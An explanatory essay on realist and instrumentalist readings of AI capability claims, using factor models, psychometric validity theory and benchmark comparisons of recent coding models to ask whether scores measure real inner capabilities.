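# Realism and instrumentalism about the latent capabilities of AI models

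## What the dispute is about

Realism and instrumentalism about AI capabilities are opposing views of what it means to say that an AI model can reason, write software or do mathematics. Realists hold that a word such as "reasoning" names a property that the model has whether or not anybody tests it, and that this property helps cause the model's test scores. Instrumentalists hold that such words are tools for summarising scores and predicting new ones, and that using them does not require belief in an inner cause. "Capability" is the neutral term for what these words ascribe to a model.

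The dispute is an instance of an older one in the philosophy of science, where someone can be a realist about electrons and an instrumentalist about centres of gravity. It most closely resembles psychologists' debate over whether intelligence and personality tests measure something in the person. AI researchers adopted much of the vocabulary of those tests, often without settling that question. *Position* (2025), which calls for a theory of capability, criticises evaluators for treating scores as measurements of capability without specifying what the word means. A single work can use both realist and instrumentalist language. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) refers to capabilities "causing" benchmark scores, then concedes that the statistical model behind the phrase is purely observational.

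### An example: "better at coding"

On 9 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a model, Claude Fable 5.2, which it claimed "sets a new bar in coding" (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI had already claimed the state of the art in software engineering on the launch page of Fable's main rival, *GPT-6 Astra*. Franzen (2026) compared the published scores in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Fable scored 49.1% and Astra 42.8% on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a change to real open-source software is good enough for the project to accept. On FrontierSWE v2, another software engineering test, Fable scored 69.9% and Astra 65.5%. An engineer who reads these figures may well say that Fable is better at coding than Astra.

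FrontierCode 2.0 is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) compare benchmarks with psychological tests, with models as the test takers and tasks as the test items. In both settings, the score differs from the construct, the attribute the designers want the test to measure. For FrontierCode, the score is 49.1% and the construct is something like programming skill. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures its construct.

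Nobody observes skill at programming directly. Statisticians treat it as a latent variable, a quantity that they infer from scores by means of a model; a single "coding" number worked out from results on ten benchmarks would be one. In factor analysis, a technique for describing many correlated scores with a few numbers, such a latent variable is a factor, and each test has a loading, which states how strongly its scores depend on the factor. A benchmark of bug fixing might have a high loading on a coding factor and a benchmark of French grammar a loading near zero. With one factor the model is

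x_j = λ_j θ + e_j

Here x_j is a model's score on benchmark j minus the average score of all the models in the comparison. For FrontierCode 2.0, Fable's x_j is 49.1% minus that average. Each model has a single value on the factor, θ (theta), which people will want to call its coding capability. The loading λ_j (lambda) is how much the score on benchmark j rises when θ rises by one unit, and it differs by benchmark but not by model. The remainder e_j covers whatever affects this score and not the others, such as a quirk of the grading, familiarity with one programming language, or luck. It can also cover the settings of the run. Franzen notes that Fable scored worse on FrontierCode at its highest effort setting than at a lower one.

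The equation comes with the assumption that the remainders on different benchmarks are unrelated across models, so that θ accounts for everything the scores have in common. The equation does not fix the unit of θ, because doubling every θ and halving every λ leaves the predicted scores unchanged.

Subtracting Astra's equation from Fable's shows that the gap between their scores on each benchmark is λ_j times the difference in θ, plus the difference in remainders. The gaps are 6.3 points on FrontierCode and 4.4 on FrontierSWE. If the remainders cancelled out, Fable would have the higher θ, and FrontierCode's loading would be about 1.4 times FrontierSWE's. Scores from two models are not enough to tell whether the remainders cancel, so analysts fit the equation to many models at once. The remainders do not always cancel. In a table from the coding tool Kiro comparing an earlier pair of models,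 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Fable 5 by 3 points on DeepSWE v1.1 and by 5.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but lost by 15.4 on SWE-Bench Pro. Whichever model has the higher θ, the remainders must account for at least one result that favors the other.

### What each reading leads one to expect

A realist reads the engineer's sentence as saying that Fable has more of something than Astra and scores higher because of it. The equation is then a causal claim that θ affects every x_j. An instrumentalist reads the sentence as saying that Fable has tended to score higher than Astra on the tests people group under "coding" and will probably continue to. θ is then a convenient summary of that record.

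Realists and instrumentalists use different criteria to choose between summaries of benchmark results. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, publishes two summaries for coding. One is part of its general index. Coding makes up a quarter of the version announced in October (Artificial Analysis, 2026), with FrontierCode 2.0 at 15% and Terminal-Bench 4.0 at 10%. The other is a separate index on the firm's *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*, which weights three benchmarks equally, including one made up of technical questions and answers. A realist can ask which index is closer to the models' actual coding capability. An instrumentalist prefers the index that better predicts whatever the user cares about, so different users may need different ones.

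If somebody writes a new test that draws on coding skill, the realist expects the lead to carry over, however unfamiliar the format, because whatever caused the old lead will also affect the new results. The instrumentalist expects the same because similar tests have ranked models alike before, but is less confident the less the new test resembles those. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (September 2026) used ten tasks from private company code that is not on the public internet. Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2, came first with 38.8%, and GPT-6 Astra came second. This agrees with the research organisation Epoch AI's software engineering index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Fable 5.1 led Astra on that index by 167 to 164, even though Astra led overall. Both the realist and the instrumentalist would have predicted this result.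 Had the order been reversed, the realist would have had to say that one of the tests did not measure what it was meant to or that the earlier verdict on the models was wrong, while the instrumentalist would have narrowed the range of tests that the summary covers.

Changes inside the model separate the two more sharply. A large language model is a neural network: a very large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, the weights, come from training. As it processes a piece of text it computes further numbers, its activations. Researchers who study or alter this machinery use four terms:

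- A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that reproduces its behaviour on a task, for instance the parts that suffice for adding two numbers.
- An intervention is a change that somebody makes to one variable from outside in order to see what else changes, such as raising one activation while the model writes code.
- Ablation means switching off or overwriting part of the network to see which behaviour disappears, for instance silencing a group of units and finding that the model no longer closes its brackets.
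- Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on chosen data or tasks, such as an extra course of bug fixes in Python.

If θ is a cause, an intervention that lowers it by d should lower each coding score by λ_j times d, where λ_j is that benchmark's loading. FrontierCode and FrontierSWE should therefore fall together, in proportion to their loadings. Fine-tuning that strengthens the capability itself should likewise raise scores on coding tests that look nothing like the training data. Instrumentalists don't predict any of this. If the fine-tuning raises the score on one benchmark but not the other, they recompute θ as a summary of the new scores. They can also accept a shared mechanism if someone finds one, and use it to help make predictions, but it is then less clear which realist claim they still reject.

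OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points lower on the three-part coding index than the model it replaced. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) attributes this to a 14-point drop on the question-and-answer benchmark, where the new model more often leaves out key facts. If the benchmarks are weighted equally, that drop alone would lower the index by nearly five points, so the other two scores must have risen slightly between them. A realist thinks there is a fact about whether the model got worse at coding, which the index does not settle. θ may have held steady or risen while a change in how the model writes its answers pulled down the remainder for the question-and-answer benchmark. An instrumentalist can report the fall, and can offer a customer who wants code rather than explanations a summary without that benchmark, but sees no further fact about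 which of the two numbers is right.

Refusals raise the same difficulty. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and software engineering. Safety classifiers, which filter dangerous requests, lowered the overall scores of some leading models. The team therefore published a second ranking that leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment and gives partial credit, and thinks either ranking could be defended as the correct one. The filters make a model less useful in those fields, but marking it down for refusing seems unfair if the aim is to measure its intelligence. The argument about usefulness requires only a forecast of what customers will get. The argument about unfairness is easiest to understand if the model has intelligence that the score doesn't reflect, although an instrumentalist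 could restate it as a forecast of what the model would score with the filters off.

### Existence, cause and knowledge

People arguing about capabilities often conflate three questions: whether the capability exists, whether it causes the scores, and whether anyone can know its value. The answer to one can be yes while the answer to another is no.

Something can exist without causing the scores. The average of Fable's coding results exists, since anyone can compute it, but it did not produce those results. Likewise, a capability can exist without producing the scores if it is identified with a pattern of behaviour. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, considers this view as a fallback for realists and finds that it gives up the causal claim. On this view, a model's performance on theory-of-mind tasks, which are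 about what other people believe, may correlate with its performance on reasoning tasks, but neither causes the other.

A capability could also exist and cause scores even if testers can't determine its value. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. If hacking skill is a property of the network, both have it equally. A tester with access only to Fable might still record a much lower score.

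One can know a lot about a score without taking a view on its cause. Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguish a model's empirical error, its average error on the tasks in the benchmark, from its expected error, the average over the whole population of tasks from which the benchmark is sampled. The expected error can be inferred from the empirical error if the evaluation tasks are independent of the model (it did not train on them, for example), are drawn independently from one distribution, and are numerous enough. On 132 tasks, the number in Artificial Analysis' version of FrontierCode, a pass rate near one half has a standard error of at most about four percentage points. This reasoning does not depend on what goes on inside the model, and it applies only to tasks of the same sort. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore treat the causal account of validity as a theory of what there is and the account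 in terms of justified inferences as a theory of what we can know, and they regard the two as complementary.

### The main positions

Causal realism is the most demanding view. In the psychologist Denny Borsboom's version, a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. In the example, Fable's lead measures coding capability only if a difference in that capability caused it.

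Instrumentalists hold that a capability term need only organise past results and predict new ones. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) adopts a related but stricter view, defining capability as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol and taking no position on its internal mechanics. Most instrumentalists would let the term cover many protocols, as long as the predictions were accurate.

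A third view defines a construct by its relations to other constructs and to observations. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed this view in 1955, calling the set of relations a nomological network, and Freiesleben defends it for language models. "Reasoning" then means whatever has a certain place in the network, for instance whatever correlates with working memory and is independent of emotional intelligence. Researchers can check those relations without first deciding whether anything in the model corresponds to the word.

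The real-patterns view comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On this view, a capability is a regularity in what the model does. It is real if it supports prediction and makes it possible to describe the model's behavior more briefly than by recording it in full. It need not correspond to any single component.

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) start from the word "can". They propose that a model has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried".

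### Why access to the inside might matter

Psychologists conducted this debate about human minds, whose inner workings they could barely examine. Anyone with a model's weights can copy the model, remove one component, give the copy the same test and record every activation, which is impossible with a person. Freiesleben adds that it is easy to run the same model on more benchmarks, whereas it is difficult to test the same people on many constructs. Researchers can therefore test the forecast that coding scores will fall together, in proportion to their loadings. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* identifies interventions on circuits as a way to overcome the limits of purely observational work. Harding and Sharadin allow that the test for a capability may include conditions on internal states, for example that the model represent a certain property of its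 input.

How much this will help is disputed. Freiesleben considers the findings about mechanisms fragmentary because they mostly concern narrow matters such as addition or facts about particular places. He would want robust mappings for something as complex as reasoning before accepting the realist's case. It is also unclear where to look. Real-SWE ranks each model together with its harness, the surrounding software that lets it open files and run commands, whereas Harding and Sharadin count only the core network as the model and treat everything around it as background conditions. If part of Fable's success comes from the harness, the weights hold only part of the cause. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell the use of Fable and Astra without releasing the weights, so most outside researchers can see these models' answers but not what produced them, much like the psychologists.

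## Does a valid test require a real cause?

Causal realists think a valid test requires a real cause. They use the definition in *The concept of validity* (2004), by Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, which requires that the attribute being tested exists and causes the differences in scores. On this definition, validity does not depend on what anyone knows, so FrontierCode could be a valid test of programming skill before anyone had shown that it was. It could also agree with every other coding benchmark and still be invalid, for example if the models differed only in how familiar they were with the graders' preferred style.

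### The argument from latent variable models

A year earlier, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), the same three psychologists had given a reason to accept this definition. They argued that anyone who uses a latent variable model in the ordinary way is already committed to realism.

Borsboom and colleagues start from an ambiguity in the term "latent variable". It can mean θ in the equation x_j = λ_j θ + e_j, where θ is a mathematical symbol and the equation by itself has no implications for the world. In practice it also means a number that analysts calculate from real scores, usually as a weighted sum. That number isn't latent, but analysts call it an estimate, and Borsboom and colleagues ask what it estimates. It can't be the symbol θ, because people use an IQ score to estimate intelligence, which has to be part of the same world as the person who took the test.

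A good fit between the model and the scores does not settle what θ stands for, so the analyst has to bring in a view of θ from outside the data. Wood (1978) treated coin tosses as answers to test questions and showed that they perfectly fit the Rasch model, a standard model in educational testing, though nobody believes in an ability to toss heads. Similarly, psychologists explain certain covariances with five personality factors, but six types of person would fit the same covariances equally well.

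Operationalists hold that a concept means nothing more than the procedure for measuring it. In a test with three items, a, b and c, items a and b make up one procedure and items b and c another, so on this view the two pairs measure different things. Factor analysts ask whether all three items measure a single thing, a question that makes no sense if operationalists are right. Operationalists also cannot explain adaptive testing, in which people answer different questions and receive scores on the same scale.

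Borsboom and colleagues object that instrumentalists, who treat θ as a mere tool, cannot explain why the tool works. They also object that instrumentalists cannot justify the weights, because factor analysts derive them by assuming that θ generated the scores. The second objection is a good one against an analyst who derives weights this way but does not accept that assumption. It is weaker against one who chooses weights for a purpose. For example, a software firm could use whichever weighting of coding benchmarks best predicted how many of a model's changes its engineers would accept, without assuming anything about what generated the scores.

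Constructivists think θ is a construction of the human mind that does not exist apart from measurement. Borsboom and colleagues argue against them from the direction of dependence between θ and the test scores. In a reflective model, the scores depend on θ. For example, people's dominance causes them to agree that they would make good military leaders. In a formative model, θ depends on the scores, as when a pay rise improves someone's socioeconomic status rather than the reverse. Artificial Analysis' general index is also formative, because a better FrontierCode result raises the index and nobody thinks the index caused the result. Psychologists use reflective models for intelligence and personality, but constructivists have no obvious reason to do so.

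Constructivists also have trouble explaining how a conclusion drawn from a test could be mistaken. Suppose that John's weighted sum is higher than Jane's, and a tester concludes that John is more intelligent. Test theory can give the probability that this conclusion is wrong, but the conclusion can be wrong only if John and Jane have true positions on the scale. Borsboom and colleagues quote Samuel Messick, whose own theory of validity they would later attack: "One must be an ontological realist in order to be an epistemological fallibilist." Switching to Bayesian statistics doesn't help, because a Bayesian who spreads probability over the possible values of a parameter is certain that it has one of them.

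A constructivist might reply that calling a model "true" just means that it fits the observations. But a model with one latent variable can fit exactly as well as a model with two correlated ones. If truth is only a matter of fit, assuming that either model is true amounts to assuming that the other is too. The analyst can then end up estimating the correlation between two latent variables while assuming there is only one.

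Borsboom and colleagues claim only that the realist reading is the natural one, and they leave it to constructivists to work out another. They deny that a good model fit obliges anyone to believe that θ exists. They compare the realist assumption to that of random sampling, which statisticians routinely make although truly random samples are rare. An analyst who publishes a coding factor with a margin of error is therefore treating coding capability as something that exists, but publishing the estimate is not evidence that it does.

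### Differences between individuals

Realists also have to explain how the attribute is related to the scores, and the natural answer is that it causes them. Borsboom and colleagues accept this answer only for differences between individuals. Psychologists usually collect data from many people who each take the tests once. Such data can support the claim that differences in intelligence cause differences in scores, but not the claim that Einstein's intelligence produced his answers. This is because a cause has to vary along with its effect, and the standard model treats each person's θ as a constant.

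Borsboom and colleagues think that the statement "Einstein would have scored lower if he had been less intelligent" is really a comparison between people. It means that the score would have been lower if the tester had drawn somebody less intelligent. They contrast this with height, because platform shoes make Einstein taller and he can then reach the same shelves as a taller person. Nobody has shown that intelligence works like this. Intelligence also doesn't appear as a step when Einstein continues the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, tries out some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two and writes down 13.

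Molenaar and colleagues demonstrated the gap in simulations. They gave each simulated person a different inner structure, so that one person's scores varied over time along one factor, another's along two, and so on. A model with one or two factors fitted everyone's scores at a single moment very well, even when most individuals had some other structure.

"Fable fixed this bug because it is good at coding" is the same kind of claim as the one about Einstein. A leaderboard compares models, so at most it supports the claim that Fable scores higher than Astra because Fable has more coding capability.

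Whether the claim about the individual is also true depends on the attribute. Borsboom and colleagues call an attribute locally homogeneous if one latent variable explains both the differences between individuals and the changes within each of them, as may be true of arousal. An attribute is locally heterogeneous if different individuals change along different dimensions. It is locally irrelevant if it is so stable that it explains no variation within any individual. Borsboom and colleagues find it embarrassing that psychologists can't say which of these labels fits intelligence.

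### Weinberger's objection

The philosopher Naftali Weinberger (2015) objected that no cause can operate only between individuals. He relied on Judea Pearl's theory of causation, in which X causes Y if setting X from outside would change Y. On that theory, a cause in a population must be a cause in at least one part of it, and Weinberger took the relevant parts to be individual people. So if intelligence causes test scores, at least one person's scores would change if their intelligence did. Only locally homogeneous attributes would then count as causes.

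In *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015), Borsboom replies that a person's θ is only a position relative to other people. If θ is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, "John's θ is 1" means that he is above 84% of people. We could move John to 0 by making him less intelligent, or by leaving him alone and changing the rest of the population until its mean rises to 1. His test score relative to the others falls either way, so an intervention on θ need not change John at all. Smoking is different, because whether John smokes is not defined relative to other people. But Borsboom concedes that he doesn't find the purely between-person reading desirable or plausible, since researchers who look for genes for intelligence or test antidepressants are not interested in changing everyone else.

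The reply also applies to AI models. The x_j in the equation are deviations from the average of the models being compared, so removing the weaker half of the leaderboard lowers Fable's θ even though Fable still solves 49.1% of the FrontierCode tasks. The reply therefore supports a causal reading of rankings, but it is of little use to a customer who wants to know what Fable will do. That customer needs the kind of claim Weinberger asked for, about what would happen if this model's capability changed.

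Researchers can test such claims about AI models in ways that psychologists can't with people. Suppose that test takers at a certain level have a 70% chance of answering an item correctly. Each of them may succeed 70% of the time, or 70% of them may always succeed while the rest always fail. To find out which is true of people, a tester would have to ask each person the same question repeatedly and erase their memory of it each time. Borsboom and colleagues conclude that the assumption linking individuals to the population is untestable. But a language model without a memory feature starts each session afresh, so a tester can ask it the same question a hundred times and count the correct answers.

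Checkpoints are more informative about change. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training, so testing a series of them is like testing one person repeatedly over several years. An analyst can fit the equation to one model's checkpoints and see whether the loadings match those found across finished models. Suppose that, across models, an increase in θ that adds 5 points on FrontierSWE adds 7 on FrontierCode. If coding capability is locally homogeneous, a checkpoint that scores 5 points higher than an earlier one on FrontierSWE should score about 7 points higher on FrontierCode. If it scores no higher on FrontierCode, the model has improved along some other dimension. If one developer's models pass this test and another's fail it, the capability is locally heterogeneous.

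Comparing checkpoints from training raises three complications. Most scores rise during training, so even unrelated skills will be correlated across checkpoints, and the analyst has to check whether departures from the general trend are also correlated. Training also changes many things at once, so the difference between two checkpoints is not an intervention on coding capability alone. Finally, the weights stay fixed once training is over, so differences in capability can still explain why one finished model scores higher than another, but not why the same model succeeds on one run and fails on the next.

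### Validity without a cause

Cronbach and Meehl test a measure by checking whether its correlations match those predicted by the construct's nomological network, and their account of validity includes no claim about an inner cause. In his doctoral dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, Borsboom complains that psychologists do not have networks of the kind found in physics. He calls their loosely defined and vaguely connected notions "nomological sketchwork" and says they are compatible with too many interpretations. According to Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct validity with nomological networks, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

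Messick, and later Michael Kane, took an argument-based approach. As Hood (2009) explains in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, Borsboom treats validity as a property of the test, while Messick treats it as a property of the inferences people draw from the scores. A firm that buys Fable because of its FrontierCode result infers that the model will do well on similar tasks, then that it will do well on the firm's own code, and then that it is worth the price. Each inference needs its own evidence, and a score can support one without supporting the next.

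This approach avoids the question of existence, but Freiesleben sees two drawbacks. First, Messick counted the ethical consequences of using a test as bearing on its validity, which makes it hard to say where validity is established. Second, the approach does little to clarify what a word such as "reasoning" means. Kane himself accepted that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network to support them.

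The same benchmark can be valid on one of the three accounts and invalid on another. A benchmark might correlate with other benchmarks as the theory predicts, and buyers might reliably use it to predict which model will suit them, even though no single attribute inside the models produces the scores. On the causal theory, this benchmark is invalid. For Cronbach and Meehl, it is a valid measure of the construct that the network defines, and for Messick and Kane, the buyers' inference is valid.

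### Freiesleben's case for networks

Freiesleben argues that the causal theory is too strict for research on language models. He thinks it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, as opposed to behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning, and he puts the burden of proof on the realist. He considers the mechanisms found so far too narrow to meet that burden. He also thinks it would be too restrictive for a realist to conclude that benchmarks don't measure capabilities at all, because people find capability words useful for describing and predicting what models do.

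This does not refute the causal theory, which lays down what a valid test would require and does not assert that any benchmark meets the requirement. If nobody knows whether reasoning exists inside a model, it follows that nobody knows whether reasoning benchmarks are valid. A causal realist can accept that, go on using the benchmarks for prediction, and decline to call them measurements. Freiesleben therefore also has to show that a network gives people enough to justify the word "measure". He sets out a procedure with four steps, using reasoning as the example:

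1. Researchers define the network before they write any tests. Freiesleben takes his from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning in the middle and a general factor at the top. The tasks that belong to reasoning include continuing sequences, solving syllogisms and planning. Reasoning should rise with working memory and be independent of emotional intelligence.
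2. They build a benchmark for each task. An item for sequence continuation might be 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, with 21 as the correct answer. The items should represent the task, and the models should not have met them in training. Two separately built benchmarks for one task should agree. If people want to use the scores to choose a model for filling in tax forms, the scores should predict success at that.
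3. They combine the task scores into a weighted average for reasoning, calculate it for every model on a leaderboard, and compare its correlations with the predicted ones.
4. If theory and data conflict, they revise the benchmarks or the network. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because researchers have only begun to develop good practice in designing them. If there is no conflict, they can conclude that the benchmark measures reasoning relative to that network.

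The procedure is much more demanding than current practice, in which researchers often start by writing a "reasoning" benchmark. But it has some of the same problems as the latent variable models. The correlations in step 3 are calculated across a leaderboard, so they concern differences between models. Freiesleben treats a language model that scores extremely high on reasoning and very low on working memory as an example of a conflict between theory and data. But one such model is compatible with a strong positive correlation across the rest. To count it as a conflict, he needs the relation to hold within each model, and a comparison between models can't establish that.

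It is also doubtful whether a network can single out one construct. The example has two relations to other capabilities, and processing speed might satisfy both as well as reasoning does. Ties to particular tasks narrow the choice, and more relations would narrow it further. Freiesleben is right that such relations are easier to collect for language models than for people. He also admits that a theory of human abilities may be wrong about models. If it is, revising the network would change the meaning of "reasoning". Two laboratories with different networks would also be measuring different things under the same name. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* proposes that researchers evaluate the theory of a construct separately from the test.

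Borsboom and colleagues object more bluntly that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Two benchmarks can correlate perfectly while measuring different attributes, if those attributes go together in every model tested. Freiesleben replies that correlations are at least necessary, because any causal structure would produce them, and that even without such a structure, a match between theory and data partly justifies using the vocabulary of human psychology. The claim about necessity is slightly too strong, since a capability that all the models on a leaderboard have to the same degree causes no correlation between their scores. Freiesleben otherwise concedes that correlations are not enough. The same correlations could appear with or without a common cause, and only a common cause would give a reason to expect them to persist when developers change how they train their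 models.

### A working assumption or a justified belief

Some of the disagreement disappears once we separate the realism that researchers assume in their work from the realism that they are entitled to believe. In *Latent Variable Realism in Psychometrics* (2008), Hood argues that psychometric practice requires people to regard abilities as real, whatever philosophy they profess. He considers this commitment harmless and productive. He also asks whether realism about *g*, the general factor of intelligence, is tenable, which depends on what the realist means by it. Hood denies that *g* is a cause within individuals and thinks it makes sense only as a relation between them, but he adds that statistical models of *g* constrain theories of what goes on in each person.

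Hood later argued that practice requires a weaker assumption. *Psychological Measurement and Methodological Realism* (2013) defends "minimal epistemic realism", the view that hypotheses about unobservable entities can in principle be justified. On this view, somebody who fits a reflective model is testing a hypothesis and can remain agnostic about whether the latent variable exists. This undercuts only part of the 2003 argument, because Hood agrees with Borsboom that trying to estimate somebody's ability makes no sense unless one believes that the ability exists.

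Peterson (2017), in *Methodological empiricism and the choice of measurement models in social sciences*, thinks that researchers need to believe even less, only that data could justify accepting a model as a good fit to the observations. The main example is a questionnaire about psychological needs at work, answered by 1,200 people. One common rule for deciding which items belong to a factor keeps all twelve items, while another keeps only six, two for each of three needs. Both resulting models pass the usual tests of fit. On an index where 0.9 is acceptable, the longer model scores 0.946 and the shorter 0.998. Peterson regards the two as incompatible and concludes that the data can't justify believing both are true.

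The example shows that passing a test of fit is poor grounds for believing a model. It is less damaging to minimal epistemic realism, which requires only that some possible evidence would be enough to justify belief. That evidence may be out of reach for human abilities, but for AI models it could include experiments on checkpoints and weights. An analyst can therefore reasonably adopt realism about coding capability as a working assumption and decide later whether to believe it.

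Defenders of the causal theory have to show that something corresponding to "coding" exists in individual models, and that changing it in one model changes that model's scores as comparisons between models predict. If they can defend only the claim about differences between models, θ describes only how models compare with one another. Freiesleben has to defend the premise that enough relations between benchmarks can pick out a single construct. Anyone who uses these relations to predict how new models will perform on new tasks also has to explain, without assuming a common cause, why the relations should hold for those models and tasks.

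## What correlations between benchmark scores show

Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on most others, so if Fable is good at coding, it is probably good at mathematics too. Factor analysts measure how strong this tendency is and how few factors they need to reproduce it. They usually report a factor's share of the variance, which is the proportion of the spread in scores across models that it accounts for. If scores are standardized, a loading of 0.8 means that the factor accounts for 0.8², or 64%, of the variance on that test, and the factor's overall share is the average of these squares. Some analysts instead use the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variance. Its share tends to be somewhat larger because it also includes some of the variance specific to individual tests.

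### The first studies

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They extracted three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension (33% of the variance), language modelling, or predicting the next word (31%), and reasoning (17%). The fit was poor, at 0.70 on an index where 0.95 is good, but a second method better suited to small samples produced much the same factors. The factors were also correlated, with comprehension and reasoning at 0.51, which is consistent with a more general factor underlying them.

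Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, reported a general factor from 591 language models and 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human ability tests. They had expected a general factor above four abilities familiar from research on humans, but that statistical model produced negative variances, which are impossible. Their final model has a general factor that accounts for 65.6% of the variance and a weaker factor for knowledge and reading. To make it fit, they had to let three pairs of tests correlate beyond what the factors explained. They also concede that their tests were narrow, which may have made the general factor look stronger. None was spatial, and three knowledge tests from the same large exam correlated at 0.98 or more.

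### One factor or eight

The later studies disagree about the number of factors. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed 156 models' scores on ten popular benchmarks, taken from Artificial Analysis. They used parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than factors found in random data. One factor met this test. It explained 75% of the variance and had a loading above 0.76 on every benchmark. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70% of the variance in another dataset, but parallel analysis allows up to three factors.

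Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in the scores of 60 models from 24 families on 44 tasks. They named each factor after the tasks with the highest loadings on it, so one dominated by medical, legal and scientific questions became "Domain QA". Removing 30% of the models at random barely changed the factors. When the researchers extracted only six or seven factors, some of the eight merged or disappeared. But one of the eight, social and ethical judgment, has no loading above 0.38, and the researchers do not claim that eight is the only correct number.

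Part of the disagreement comes from the rules for counting factors. Maimon and colleagues kept factors that account for more variance than a single average task, up to a total of about 85%. With 44 tasks, a factor needs only 2.3% of the variance to be kept, whereas with ten benchmarks it would need 10%. They also rotated the factors so that each loads strongly on a limited set of tasks, which disperses a general factor among the others. The eight factors are therefore compatible with a large general factor in the same scores.

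*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six structures directly, using answers to individual questions from six benchmarks. The answers came from more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The misfit column below shows how far the correlations implied by each structure are from the real ones, with zero as a perfect fit. The last column shows the probability that, among answers held out of the analysis, a correct answer has a higher predicted chance of being correct under that structure than a wrong one does, where guessing would give 0.5.

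| Structure | Misfit (RMSEA) | Prediction (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated factors, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A general factor acting through six benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Six correlated factors | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor: a general factor plus six unrelated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor with correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

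Hardy and colleagues prefer the plain bifactor structure, which does well in both columns, but its lead is small. The structure in which the general factor acts through the benchmark factors is almost as good, and six unrelated factors predict held-out answers equally well. However, unrelated factors imply no correlation between benchmarks, and the benchmarks are clearly correlated. So these data favour some general factor over none, but provide little evidence about how it is connected to the narrower ones.

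The evidence for the benchmark factors is weaker. Hardy and colleagues shuffled the questions among the benchmarks at random and found that the more flexible structures still fitted well. A good fit is therefore little reason to think that the factor for a particular benchmark corresponds to a distinct ability. A ranking by the general factor correlates at 0.86 with the leaderboard's ranking, but only one model is in the top 1% of both.

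### Change over time

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) asked whether the first component weakened as developers began to build models specialised in reasoning. The data cover 39 major releases from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the scores are missing. For the 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. Krakauer then divided the releases into four periods and used four benchmarks. The first component's share of the variance was 79% up to February 2023, 92% in the following year, 80% in mid-2024 and 64% after that.

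The evidence that the first component's share fell is weak, because the four periods contain only three, eight, seven and four models. Four models can differ along at most three components, so the first must account for at least a third of the variance whatever the scores are, and one unusual model can change its share a great deal. When Krakauer instead added the models one by one in order of release, the first component's share stayed above 90%.

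Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the five-benchmark scores. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, which he takes as a sign of specialised abilities hidden beneath the general one. But the subtraction alone would produce an average of −0.25 if the five tests had equal loadings and equally large, unrelated remainders. The exceptions are more informative. Two benchmarks of difficult mathematics and science remained correlated at 0.59, and a benchmark of school arithmetic and one of short programs at 0.53. This suggests two narrower groups of benchmarks, though the data cover only 19 models.

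### Many small abilities

A dominant factor is good evidence that benchmarks overlap, and that ten good results are much less than ten independent pieces of evidence that a model is capable. It is less clear that a single ability produced the factor. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, the statistical regularity, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that explains the regularity. Charles Spearman described the regularity in human test scores in 1904 and thought such a capacity existed. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that many small, unrelated abilities would produce the same regularity if each test drew on a large sample of them.

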